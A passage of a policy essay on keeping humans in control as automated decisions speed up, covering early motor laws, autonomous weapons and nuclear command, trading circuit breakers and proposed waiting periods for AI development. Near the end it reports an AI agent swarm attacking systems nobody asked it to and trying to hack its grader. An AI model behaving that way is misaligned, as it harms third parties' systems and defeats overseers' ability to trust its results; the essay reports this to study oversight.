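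Parliament loosened the rule in stages. In 1878 it dropped the national requirement for a flag and reduced the distance to 20 yards. By the 1890s, campaigners were complaining that France and Germany were getting ahead in making motor cars. The Locomotives on Highways Act of 1896 let vehicles under three tons travel without a person walking ahead. It also allowed them up to 14 miles an hour, which the government immediately cut to 12, so the twelve-mile journey now took an hour.

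Other protections slowly replaced the walker. The Motor Car Act of 1903 raised the limit to 20 miles an hour and required number plates and driving licenses, but not a driving test. Parliament did not require drivers to insure against injuring other people until 1930, in a law that also abolished the speed limit for cars. More than 7,000 people died on British roads that year. In 1934, Parliament restored a speed limit in towns, now 30 miles an hour, and introduced a test for new drivers.

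The comparison with AI is strongest on economics. The walker was a minor burden while engines were slow and became intolerable once they were fast, and foreign competition strengthened the case for removing the rule. The later laws also served some of the purposes discussed above. Number plates made harm traceable, and insurance let victims receive compensation even if the driver had no money. But Britain did not require that insurance until 34 years after it freed light vehicles from the walker.

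Unlike a reviewer, however, the walker mainly warned other people about the machine and did not examine its decisions, and a driver still steered after the walker had gone. Removing the last reviewer from an AI agent is more like removing the driver. The danger to horses also faded as horses left the roads, while an agent's errors may matter more as people rely on it for more tasks. A pedestrian hit by a car in 1904 knew what had happened and could look for the number plate, but someone refused a loan today may not know that an AI system was involved.

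## When an opponent sets the pace: weapons and nuclear command

A firm that loses customers to a faster rival because it keeps its human reviewers can usually reverse that decision the next year, but a warship that waits too long for permission to fire may already have sunk. In war, the harm from waiting depends on what the enemy can do in the meantime, and the enemy has every reason to make that harm severe.

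States also face much less pressure than firms to pay for their mistakes. Courts can try individuals for war crimes, but no court routinely makes a government compensate foreign civilians whom its forces kill in error. A government does bear the loss when its weapons kill its own soldiers or anger an ally, so one would expect armies to work harder to avoid friendly fire than to avoid killing foreign civilians.

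Restraint is also hard to see from outside. Satellites can count missile silos, but an armed drone looks the same whether or not a person approves each shot, and a software update can change that overnight. Each government can therefore assume the worst about its rivals. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), a June order to speed up the use of AI in national security, asserts that America's competitors use autonomous technologies "with little regard for appropriate human oversight". A rival that did maintain human oversight would struggle to prove it, and in the race models described earlier, restraint is harder to sustain when conduct is hidden.

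How much these differences matter depends on how long a decision can wait:

| Decision | Time available | Where people usually stand | Who suffers most from a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intercepting a missile | Seconds to about a minute | In or on the loop | Friendly aircrews |
| Striking a planned target | Often hours or days | In the loop, sometimes only nominally | People at or near the target |
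| Steering a small attack drone | Seconds once the radio link fails | In the loop until then, out of it afterwards | People near the target |
| Launching nuclear weapons | Minutes, or far longer for a state that can retaliate later | In the loop | Everyone |

### Missile defense

A missile flying at 1,500 meters a second will arrive 30 seconds after radar detects it 45 kilometers away. If an interceptor needs 15 seconds to reach it, the crew has 15 seconds to decide. If ten missiles arrive together, the crew has 1.5 seconds for each. An attacker can leave too little time for human approval just by firing more missiles, which is why armies and navies have used defenses with automatic modes for decades.

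The American Patriot system has two modes. In one, the crew must approve each launch. In the other, the system fires by itself unless somebody stops it. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three people.

The first was a British Tornado, on March 23. The Patriot system classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and the jet did not answer the electronic challenge that identifies friendly aircraft. The British Ministry of Defence inquiry found that the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. A person made the decision, but the crew's training had stressed reacting quickly and trusting the system. The inquiry concluded that if the crew had held their fire, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

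That wait can be too dangerous for a crew. If losing the battery would be as bad as losing a friendly aircraft, holding fire is the better choice only when a false alarm is more likely than a real missile. The crew's screen showed a missile, but the number of friendly aircraft in the sky was a reason to doubt it.

Ten days later, a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy Hornet. Paul Scharre, a former soldier who led the drafting of the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, describes the incident in his 2018 book *Army of None*. The system had reported a ballistic missile that did not exist, and an officer ordered the launchers made ready. Nobody ordered a shot, but the battery was in automatic mode and fired once the launchers were ready. The people in charge thought it would not fire without their approval, when in fact they could only step in to stop it and had no time to do so.

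In 2005 the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, compared these losses with the amount of air traffic. Coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties, while Patriot crews had engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, at least eight of them successfully. The system mistakenly shot down only about one aircraft per 20,000 flights, but friendly aircraft were so much more common than missiles that this low rate still meant two shootdowns. The board recommended giving operators more oversight and control of the system's major actions. The military that made the errors had strong reasons to listen because the victims were American and British.

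### Choosing targets in Gaza

An army usually has more time to choose a target than to stop a missile, but it may not use that time. In April 2024, *+972 Magazine* and the Hebrew-language site *Local Call* published Yuval Abraham's interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They described an AI system called Lavender, which they said had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants early in the war. They said officers often spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorizing a strike, mainly to check that the person was male, and that the army knew about 10 percent of the system's identifications were wrong.

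The Israeli military rejected this account. It said it does not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one, and that Lavender is a database for cross-checking intelligence. It also said analysts must independently verify that each target meets the requirements of international law and the military's own rules. The officers were anonymous, and the military holds the records that would show how long each approval took.

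If the officers are right, one person would need about 206 hours to approve all 37,000 names. Ninety people, each working 206 hours, could have spent half an hour on each name. An army the size of Israel's could surely find ninety people, though perhaps not ninety with the right training. The officers described pressure from their own superiors to produce more targets. The enemy was not forcing the pace as an incoming missile does, since the officers said the army often struck these people at home at night.

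The 20-second approval, if it happened as described, was review in name only. The reviewers could have taken longer, and their own side bore little of the harm from a mistake. A 10 percent error rate on 37,000 names would mean 3,700 people were wrongly listed, although the army did not strike everyone on the list.

The concern extends beyond Israel. At a September 2026 hearing in Washington, critics warned that the targeting process could move faster than people can authenticate targets (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

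Rules on autonomous weapons mostly do not cover this problem. The Federation of American Scientists quotes the Pentagon's 2012 definition of an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human ..." A program that proposes a name to an officer falls outside this definition, no matter how briefly the officer reviews it. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 report from a Washington think tank, argues for changing the definition so that a kill chain, the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it, can count as a weapon system. Regulators could then examine the software that proposes targets as well as the bomb.

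### Drones that lose their operators in Ukraine

Most small attack drones in Ukraine began as remotely controlled aircraft. A pilot watches the drone's camera feed and steers the drone by radio until it hits something. Both armies jam these signals, and the link is often worst in the last few hundred meters, when the drone nears the enemy's jammers and drops behind trees or buildings.

Developers responded with software that takes over at the end of the flight. The pilot marks a target on the screen, and the drone keeps steering towards it after the signal fails. In a March 2025 report for CSIS, Kateryna Bondar wrote that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 percent to around 70–80 percent. An army would then need one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine.

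This also makes better use of pilots, who are scarce. A pilot who can fly 12 missions in a shift would hit about two targets at a 15 percent success rate and nine at 75 percent. The pilot still chooses every target but loses the chance to call off the attack in the final seconds, for example if a civilian walks up to the truck.

Most of the gain so far therefore comes without letting the machine choose the target. But once the last stretch is automatic, the pilot's time becomes the main limit, and the next way to increase each pilot's output is to assign them several drones at once. A pilot with ten drones has a tenth as much attention for each target. At some point it would be more accurate to say that the drones are choosing the targets while the pilot watches.

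Both armies also fly drones that trail a thin fiber-optic cable, which carries the video and the pilot's commands. Radio jammers cannot block the cable, so the pilot can stay in control until impact without any need for autonomy. The cable limits range, adds weight and can snag. It also does not ease the shortage of pilots, which is the other reason for autonomy.

### Nuclear launch

An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, and officers spend some of that time confirming the warning. Ronald Reagan complained in his memoirs that a president might have six minutes to decide. Governments have kept the launch decision with people, although the short time available is a reason to automate it.

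A state with missile submarines hidden at sea does not have to fire within six minutes, because it can absorb an attack and retaliate hours or days later. A president who waits may lose the missiles in their silos but can still strike back, so waiting is less dangerous than the flight time suggests.

The Soviet Union went further with Perimeter, a system that entered service in 1985. David Hoffman's history *The Dead Hand* recounts that Soviet planners considered fully automatic retaliation but decided to leave the last step to officers in a deep bunker. Those officers could launch if the leadership had activated the system in advance, sensors detected nuclear explosions and contact with the leadership had failed. This automation gave Soviet leaders more time to decide and less reason to act on an uncertain warning, because retaliation no longer depended on their survival.

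On November 16, 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to the White House. Their short statement set up no inspections and covered only the decision itself. A broader framework that the Biden administration had issued a month earlier barred US agencies from using AI to remove a person from actions critical to informing or carrying out the president's decision.

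Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who disbelieved a false alarm in 1983, had no authority to launch weapons, and his job was to inform those who did. A state could replace everyone in Petrov's position with software and still comply with the Lima statement. If a president then had six minutes left to respond to a software warning that an attack was certain, human control could amount to a nominal review by the president.

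In December 2024, Congress wrote into the annual defense act that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring "positive human actions" to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. But the June 2026 memorandum rescinded the Biden administration's memorandum on AI and national security "and associated guidance", a phrase that appears to cover the broader ban. The new memorandum does not mention nuclear weapons in its public text, but it orders a classified annex.

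The public commitment to keep people in the steps before the president's decision is now weaker than it was in 2024, but none of this suggests that the Trump administration wants machines to launch missiles. A memorandum cannot repeal an act of Congress, and the White House says it wants AI systems that respect the chain of command.

### Escalation faster than leaders can follow

In *Army of None*, Scharre argues that autonomous forces could start or widen a war that neither government wants, which he calls a "flash war". Each side programs its machines to react to the other's and keeps the instructions secret, so nobody can test how the two forces will interact before they meet. The machines may react to each other in ways neither side foresaw, as trading programs did in the Flash Crash, and do serious damage before any leader understands what is happening. No authority can halt two armies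 the way an exchange can halt trading.

Suppose two fleets are programmed to answer every attack with one 50% larger. The tenth reply will be about 58 times the size of the first shot. At one second per reply, the fleets reach that point in ten seconds. Requiring half an hour for human approval of each reply would extend this to five hours, enough time for the two leaders to telephone each other several times.

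The escalation in this example comes from the fleets' instructions, not their speed. If each fleet answered with an attack a fifth smaller than the last, the tenth reply would be about a tenth of the size of the first shot, and the fighting would die out at any speed. Speed takes away the time to notice that the instructions are bad and change them. Scharre's argument is therefore strongest where governments have reason to program a harsh response, for instance to convince an enemy that any attack will fail.

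There is little direct evidence on whether the speed of autonomous forces causes escalation, since no two large autonomous forces have fought. In 2020 researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, reported on a war game in which players used autonomous forces in a future crisis in East Asia. The speed of the systems led to escalation that the players had not intended. A game with a few players in one invented crisis shows that such escalation is plausible but gives little indication of how often it would happen.

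The usual reply is that commanders want weapons they control. A drone that attacks the wrong convoy wastes ammunition, reveals its position and may kill friendly troops, so an army with unreliable weapons will tend to lose to one with reliable weapons. Political leaders also want to keep their power, as Drexler pointed out. A general who let software decide whether to start a war would give up the most important decision of the job.

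This is a good argument against weapons that malfunction, but it is weaker against Scharre's scenario because both fleets work exactly as their commanders intended. Testing each fleet alone would find nothing wrong. Leaders may also think they have kept control because they decide when to switch the systems on, but the escalation happens afterwards. Similarly, the officer who readied the Patriot launchers in 2003 had control only until the battery fired.

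The pressure to be careful probably also weakens during a war. A government that expects to lose without autonomous weapons may accept a system that often fails, since a poor chance of winning is better than defeat. In peacetime, the same government would have good reason to keep testing the system.

### American policy on autonomous weapons

The Pentagon has regulated autonomy in weapons since 2012 through Directive 3000.09. The updated version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person in the loop. The appropriate level can vary, and a commander who decides where and when to release a weapon may be exercising enough judgment even if nobody approves each shot. According to Breaking Defense (2023), Michael Horowitz, then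 the Pentagon official responsible for the policy, stressed that the directive does not prohibit any particular weapon.

Most of the human review in the directive happens long before a battle. Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins, and three must approve it again before the military fields it. The weapon must also go through realistic testing against an enemy who adapts. If it cannot complete an attack within the time and area its operators intended, it must end the attack or request further input from a person.

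The directive exempts some weapons from the senior approvals. The main exemption covers systems that defend bases, ships and other crewed platforms against "time-critical or saturation attacks", when human approval of each shot is least practical. It applies only if an operator supervises the system and the system selects materiel targets, such as incoming missiles, rather than people. Another exemption covers the defense of remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles, even though these have nobody on board. The directive does not apply to cyber weapons.

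It is hard to tell how much the approvals have restrained anyone. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet needed the senior review. Perhaps nobody had proposed a weapon that qualified, or officials had waived the review, as the policy allows "in cases of urgent military need". DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that the department has said little about how it applies the directive to specific weapons.

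The June 2026 memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by September 3, and to review it every year. According to CSIS, this is the directive's first fixed revision cycle. The memorandum's instruction to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" makes the annual reviews more likely to loosen the rules than to tighten them. The memorandum also requires AI systems to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and its outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". A person on the loop could meet that standard, and someone who corrects the system only after a bad strike might too.

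In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Senator Gallego (2026) objected to the 90-day deadline. He warned that weaker safeguards could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths, and that a host country might respond by restricting or withdrawing American access to bases and airspace. An enemy would then have a reason to trick hastily fielded weapons into causing such an incident. Because losing access would hurt the American military itself, this argument gives even a planner who cares only about winning a reason to avoid killing an ally's civilians, but not civilians in a country where America has no bases.

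The administration has meanwhile been building an organization around these weapons. On September 30, Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the military's twelfth combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). An internal memo has since set deadlines for establishing it, according to Vincent (2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

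Congress may still add its own limits. Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defense bill to keep lethal force under human authority (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*). The House version is less specific and defers more to the Pentagon, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, which called final passage of the Senate provisions uncertain.

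### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic tried to keep people in the loop through a contract. It signed a $200 million agreement with the Pentagon in July 2025, but its terms prohibited the use of Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and for mass surveillance of Americans. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives a timeline based on the later court opinion. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On February 24 he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company three days to accept the language. Anthropic refused on February 26.

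On March 3 Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems presented a significant supply chain risk. Three days later the department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products as soon as practical, and within 180 days.

Anthropic challenged the decision in two courts because the department had relied on two legal powers. In August a federal judge in California found that one designation was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority wrote that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it from performing tasks the department considered necessary and allowed by contract (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain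 risk*).

The ruling lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its systems, though it may not be final. Anthropic has asked the court to reconsider, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably rehear the case because it has overturned rulings in the government's favor in three major cases since 2018.

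The Pentagon is reasonably concerned that a soldier could die if software stops working in the middle of an operation because a supplier disapproves. But the government's answer also removes a safeguard. The June memorandum tells agencies to ensure that no company can prevent the use of an AI system the military depends on. It also directs them, as far as the law permits, to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policy, and to bring in models from several suppliers quickly.

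Under those conditions, one company's refusal mostly affects whose model the military uses. Anthropic's terms could have kept Claude out of autonomous weapons, but not a rival's model. A supplier could preserve human approval across the military only if every other capable supplier also insisted on it, or if the military could not get an equally good model elsewhere.

### The UN talks

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers. Its 128 members work by consensus, so a single country can block a decision. On November 21, 2026, the treaty's review conference in Geneva ended without a mandate to negotiate a binding agreement, because the United States, Russia and other military powers opposed one, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate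 on autonomous weapons* (2026).

The members did agree that a group of government experts will draft an international instrument in 2027 and 2028. They will wait until it is drafted to decide whether it should be binding. The United States prefers voluntary norms, and Russia argues that existing law already covers these weapons. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that support a binding instrument or are open to negotiating one. Switzerland, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called the result a significant step forward. But the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate and repeated its call for rules that preserve "meaningful human control".

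A binding agreement would still be hard to verify. After a strike, investigators cannot tell from the wreckage whether a person chose the target. They would need the attacker's logs, which the attacker could alter and has good reasons to keep secret. An agreement might work better if it required armies to keep records that no one can secretly change and to open them after a disputed strike. Even then, the records would show that someone pressed a button but not how carefully they had thought about it.

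### When people keep the decision

Human control over nuclear launch has unusually strong support because hidden submarines make waiting less risky, a mistaken launch could destroy the country that made it, and leaders want the decision for themselves. Few other military decisions meet all three conditions. A missile defense crew cannot wait, but the risk of friendly fire gives its army a reason to supervise the system closely, and commanders can decide in advance where and when to allow automatic fire. Drone pilots can stay in control only while their communications link works and there are enough pilots.

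Choosing planned targets is the most troubling case, because people often have time to review them properly but their own side suffers little if they don't. An army can formally require human review for years without the review protecting anyone. To make it work, the army would have to provide enough reviewers, record how long they take, and investigate wrongful deaths as seriously as friendly fire.

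Governments can also make waiting safer by protecting their forces. An army that spreads its aircraft among several bases, or builds shelters and decoys, loses less if it holds fire while people check a warning. New technology could undo this protection. If AI made it easy to track submarines, a nuclear state could no longer count on retaliating later, and the six minutes Reagan complained about would put far more pressure on the person deciding.

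## Speed limits set by rule: trading halts and AI waiting periods

A stock exchange can stop every trader at once by refusing to match their orders, whereas nobody can order two armies to stop at the same moment. Electronic trading is therefore a good test of whether an imposed speed limit, meaning a deliberate delay or cap, can replace the human speed limit once competition has removed it. In 2026, AI companies and members of Congress proposed limits of this kind for AI development.

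### The race for milliseconds

Investors can bet on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, through futures contracts in Chicago or through a fund whose shares trade in New York. The two prices should move together, but when one moves first, a program can buy the cheaper one and sell the other before the gap closes, a form of arbitrage. Budish, Cramton and Shim (2013) used exchange data to study these gaps in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*. The median gap shrank from 97 milliseconds in 2005 to 7 in 2011, according to the Richmond Fed's *Research Spotlight*. A person takes roughly 250 milliseconds to react, so people had stopped making the individual trades themselves before 2005, though they still wrote the programs and decided how much money to risk.

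The opportunities stayed as profitable as before but lasted a fraction of the time. Trading firms were paying for ever faster computers and cables to compete for profits that had not grown. This resembles the two-firm example when speed creates no new value, since each firm has to keep up but the spending adds nothing to the total. *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, a later study of British shares by Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, found about one race a minute for each large company's stock. Races most often lasted 5 to 10 millionths of a second.

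Most exchanges handle orders one at a time, as they arrive. Budish, Cramton and Shim proposed that exchanges instead collect orders for a short interval and match them all at a single price. They suggested an interval of one second in 2013 and a tenth of a second in the published version of *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*. Under the current system, a trader who is 100 microseconds (millionths of a second) faster than everyone else wins every race to trade on news. With an auction every tenth of a second, that head start would help only if the news arrived in the last 100 microseconds before an auction, or about one time in a thousand. Traders would mostly have to compete on price. In a letter to American regulators, Budish and colleagues added that batching would probably make small flash crashes less likely.

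American regulators have never required batch auctions. Exchanges sell fast connections and data feeds, so they would lose revenue if speed mattered less. The Taiwan Stock Exchange matched ordinary trades in batches for years, but in March 2020 it switched to continuous trading, the method most large exchanges abroad use.

### Stopping a market

Regulators imposed limits after accidents such as the Flash Crash of May 6, 2010. That day, a mutual fund used a program to sell 75,000 S&P 500 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. According to the joint report by staff of the two American market regulators, the program was set to sell at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. Fast trading firms bought the contracts and resold them to one another, which raised the volume, so the program sold faster. In one 14-second period, these firms traded more than 27,000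 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings.

An automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange then stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed and soon began to recover. The pause helped by interrupting the programs' reactions to one another and letting other buyers' orders arrive, but it was too short for people to work out the cause. Many individual shares kept falling for several minutes, and some changed hands for a penny. Exchanges later canceled more than 20,000 trades at prices at least 60 percent higher or lower than shortly before.

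After the crash of 1987, exchanges adopted circuit breakers, rules that halt trading when prices move sharply. The market-wide rule did not apply in 2010 because it required a 10 percent fall in the Dow Jones index, which fell about 9 percent. Regulators have since tightened it. A 7 percent fall in the S&P 500 from the previous day's close now stops all American stock trading for 15 minutes, a 13 percent fall stops it for another 15, and a 20 percent fall ends trading for the day. A separate rule keeps each stock's trades within a band around its average price over the last five minutes. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that stock stops for five minutes.

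A market-wide circuit breaker that halts trading for fifteen minutes gives people time to read the news, call a client or switch off a faulty program. This puts them back in charge for a while, although it does not involve them in individual trades. Circuit breakers halted trading on four days in March 2020, as the pandemic spread.

A badly chosen trading halt can make market turmoil worse. In January 2016 China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker that paused trading after a 5 percent fall and closed the market after 7 percent. It closed the market early on its first day and again three days later, after less than half an hour of trading. Regulators then suspended the rule. As prices neared the threshold, investors had a reason to sell before trading stopped, and after the pause a further fall of only two percentage points would close the market. Halts also caused trouble in the United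 States on August 24, 2015, when exchanges halted individual stocks and funds nearly 1,300 times and traders struggled to price funds while some of the shares in them were not trading.

### Limits that work before the trade

Knight Capital, a large American stock broker, lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes on August 1, 2012. According to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the American stock market, a technician had copied new code to seven of the eight servers that routed customers' orders. The eighth still held a program that Knight no longer used, and a setting in the new system switched it on. While processing 212 small orders, the program bought and sold 397 million shares. Knight ended up with unintended positions worth about $6.65 billion.

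Knight had people on the loop, but they did not understand what they were seeing. Before the market opened, its systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, and nobody acted on them. During the crisis, engineers removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which made them fail in the same way. Knight bore almost all of the loss itself, so it had a financial reason to be careful.

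An automatic limit could have stopped the losses much sooner. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account that collected these trades, but had not connected it to any system that could block orders. If the unwanted positions had grown at a steady rate, they would have passed $2 million within the first second. The SEC had already adopted a rule in 2010 that requires brokers to check orders before they reach an exchange and reject any that exceed preset financial limits or whose price or size appears to be a mistake. In 2013 Knight paid $12 million to settle the first case under the rule.

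These checks add very little delay because people set the limits in advance and a machine enforces them, with no human review of the order. But they can only catch errors that someone can express as a number, such as too many shares or too high a price. A program that slowly makes bad investments within its limits would pass every check.

The IEX stock exchange delays every order by 350 microseconds by sending it along a route that includes 38 miles of coiled cable. If a share's price falls elsewhere, the delay gives IEX time to update orders whose prices follow the wider market before a fast trader can sell at the old price. This makes a tiny speed advantage less useful. It doesn't bring people back into trading decisions, because the delay is only about one seven-hundredth of a human reaction time.

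### Why the trading rules have lasted

The SEC has authority over every American stock exchange and broker, and each order leaves a time-stamped record. A market-wide halt hardly needs policing, because all orders must go through exchanges and other trading venues, which stop matching them. Most importantly, a firm that stops trading for 15 minutes loses nothing to its rivals, because they have stopped too, whereas the firm that keeps its reviewers in the two-firm example loses $4 million a year to a rival that removes them.

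The rules also impose little burden. Circuit breakers are rarely needed, and an automatic check takes a tiny fraction of a second. Batch auctions would have done the most to end the race, but they would also have cost exchanges the most, and exchanges have mostly avoided them. IEX's delay applies to only one exchange, so traders who dislike it can go elsewhere. It has lasted because some investors prefer to trade on IEX. NYSE American, an exchange for smaller companies, copied the delay in 2017 and dropped it about two years later.

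AI development meets few of these conditions. A company can use a new model in its own research without outsiders seeing it, and no regulator has authority over every laboratory in the world. Damage is also harder to undo. Exchanges canceled the worst trades of 2010, but a laboratory cannot easily remove what a flawed model has already contributed to its successor.

### Amodei's reasons for slowing down

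Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the industry to slow down in September 2026 for two reasons. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. METR later found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, which fits this account. Amodei also fears that such recursive self-improvement could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results.

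The other reason was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A swarm of agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program that graded their work. The economic damage was minimal, but Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable, equally misaligned swarm could take over the entire internet and perhaps cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

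Amodei argues that a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. Today's models can deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can study these problems directly. He thinks that even an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used it well. He wants companies to take enough time to make each model safe, and outside evaluators to confirm that they have, but he does not want to halt training.

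*'All Together Now' in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon's 'Blip 3.0'* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had publicly agreed with the essay by the evening of the day it appeared. Jensen Huang, head of the chip maker Nvidia, had dissented two days earlier. Agreeing required nothing of the other companies, since the essay asked for industry-wide limits that did not yet exist.

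Amodei (2026) was more specific in his second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which outlined a law that would require risk assessments, independent testing, evaluators working inside AI companies, a speed limit on self-improvement, and broader controls on the pace of development. For the speed limit, he suggested a waiting period, initially perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable model to make future models more capable. A government agency could lengthen the wait.

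Instead of adopting this wait itself, Anthropic promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), a Reuters report, took the shorter period as a sign of commercial pressure, though Amodei said the period might get longer. Anthropic also postponed pretraining its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a vast body of data. Amodei said no safety incident had caused the delay of at least six weeks, and that Anthropic would extend it if its security and safety work was not far enough along by January.

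### What a waiting period stops

A waiting period keeps a company's newest model out of one kind of work. Researchers can keep using older models, and under Anthropic's promise they can also use the new one for research that is not meant to improve capabilities. People can use the time to test the new model before it influences the next one.

A simple calculation shows how much research time the company loses. Let the wait last *w* days, and let research go *r* times as fast with the new model as with the old one. With the new model, researchers could have done the same *w* days of work in *w*/*r* days, so the loss is

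days lost per new model = w × (1 − 1/r)

| Research speed with the new model, compared with the old | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 times | 2.8 days | 12 days | 18 days |
| 2 times | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |
| 5 times | 11.2 days | 48 days | 72 days |

If the new model is only slightly better for research, the wait barely slows the company's research because the old model is nearly as useful. If the new model is much better, the research falls behind by most of the waiting period. The wait also matters more when models arrive quickly. If a company produced a new model every 30 days and had to wait 60 days before using each one in research, the best model it could use would be two generations behind its newest. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor.

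Under the proposed law, the wait would apply to models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company could avoid it by releasing many small improvements internally, none of them significant alone. It may also be hard to decide which research counts. For example, a tool that finds faults in training code helps researchers make a model both safer and more capable.

A waiting period protects people only if somebody uses it to look for problems. A laboratory could finish its tests on the second day of a two-week wait and leave the model unused for the other twelve, or discover on the thirteenth day that it needed a month. A fixed number of days is easy to check and hard to dispute, but it cannot be adjusted for how unusual a particular model is. Amodei's proposal partly addresses this by letting an agency extend the wait.

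### How much time the delays would buy

Researchers at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used their model of AI progress to estimate how long these delays would postpone dangerous systems. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports the results for an AI system that can fully automate AI research and for one that can do nearly all white-collar work. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same model to estimate the delay to superintelligence.

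| Delay | Milestone | Estimated postponement | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | AI research fully automated | about 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Nearly all white-collar work automated | about 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60- to 90-day wait | AI research fully automated | about 2 months | Lifland |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Nearly all white-collar work automated | 3.5 to 5 months | Lifland |
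| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
| Pretraining at least six weeks late | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days | Lifland |

The waits can delay a milestone by more than their own length because they apply to each new model. Gould and Bostock explain that the effect is still modest because research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind. They estimate a delay of 126 days, about a third of the year that Amodei thought could greatly reduce the risk. If the delay grew in proportion to the wait, a company would have to hold back each new model for nearly six months to gain that year.

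The pretraining delay has so little effect because Anthropic did not stop its other research. Its researchers can keep improving their methods during the six weeks, so the January run can use ideas that nobody had in November. The resulting model arrives later but should be better than the one an earlier run would have produced. The AI Futures Project estimates that this improvement makes up for all but two or three of the 42 days. Lifland thinks the true delay is slightly longer than estimated.

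These are medians from very wide ranges of outcomes. Lifland also assumed that the longer wait would begin in January 2027 and apply to every small improvement, which is stricter than Amodei's wording. Both analyses use the same model, so they would share any error in it. For example, the assumed benefit of each new AI model to research could be wrong, and the calculation above shows that this assumption can make the effect of a wait several times larger or smaller.

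A delay can also give a company time to improve security. According to The Straits Times, Anthropic moved staff to security and monitoring during its pretraining delay, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues. If some of those could have let someone steal a model, the delay may have reduced risk by more than the figure of 2 to 3 days suggests. A company could fix security problems without delaying a model, though Amodei says the delay freed people to do it.

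Other critics think the voluntary wait is far too short. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares it to slowing a car from 90 to 85 kilometers an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver should stop. Häggström assumes for the sake of argument that the decisive stage of self-improvement will take six more generations of Claude. Even if the wait delayed each generation by the full 14 days, the total delay would be only 84 days.

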